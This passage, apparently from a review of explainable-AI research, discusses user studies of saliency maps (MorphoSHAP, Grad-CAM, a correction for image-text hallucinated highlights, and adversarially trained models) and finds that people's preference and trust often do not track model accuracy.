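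In a test of the maps, 43 people saw only the part of a picture that a method had highlighted and chose the object from four classes or answered "not sure". They were right 89.7% of the time with MorphoSHAP and 91.7% with Grad-CAM. When the same people saw the whole picture, its correct label and all the maps, they chose MorphoSHAP as one of the best in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM in 15.2%. People therefore preferred MorphoSHAP by a wide margin, although it didn't help them recognise objects any better. The experiment didn't test whether the maps helped people judge if the model was right.

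*Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem with models that match pictures to text. If a user asks for a map of "cat" in a picture that contains only a dog, the map may highlight the dog. These models represent each word as a direction in a high-dimensional space, and related words point in similar directions.

For example, suppose "dog" is (1, 0) and "cat" is (0.6, 0.8). An image patch that matches "dog" perfectly is also (1, 0). Multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products gives this patch a score of 1 for "dog" and 0.6 for "cat". Bilgiç and colleagues remove the part of "cat" that points towards "dog", which leaves (0, 0.8), and rescale it to (0, 1). The patch now scores 0 for "cat", so the heatmap for "cat" no longer highlights the dog.

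In the study, 200 people looked at maps and judged which of two objects in the picture the model was focusing on, if either. The correction improved their accuracy and confidence, and they rated the maps as more helpful once they knew the answer. The paper calls this rating trust, but participants never had to decide whether to rely on a prediction. The correction might even hide a fault. If the model gives a dog picture a high score for "cat" because the words share a direction, the uncorrected highlight on the dog accurately shows the confusion.

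Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, change the model instead of the attribution method. They use adversarial training, which means training the model on pictures with small alterations chosen to cause mistakes, and they smooth one of its early layers. Plain gradient maps from these models are cleaner and less sensitive to noise added to the picture.

The researchers showed maps from three versions of each model to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that they trusted the model's classification based on the explanation. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and FMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures.

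| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Model's accuracy on FMNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |

The students trusted the models with cleaner maps more, although those models made about twice as many mistakes on ordinary pictures. The new models did cope much better with deliberately altered pictures. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training and smoothing raised accuracy on such pictures from 4.8% to 53.9%. But the students weren't rating resistance to attack, and Bhusal and colleagues didn't test whether the students could tell right classifications from wrong ones. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues had suggested making a model worse to see whether trust in it falls. This experiment came close to doing that for ordinary pictures, and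 the students' trust rose instead.
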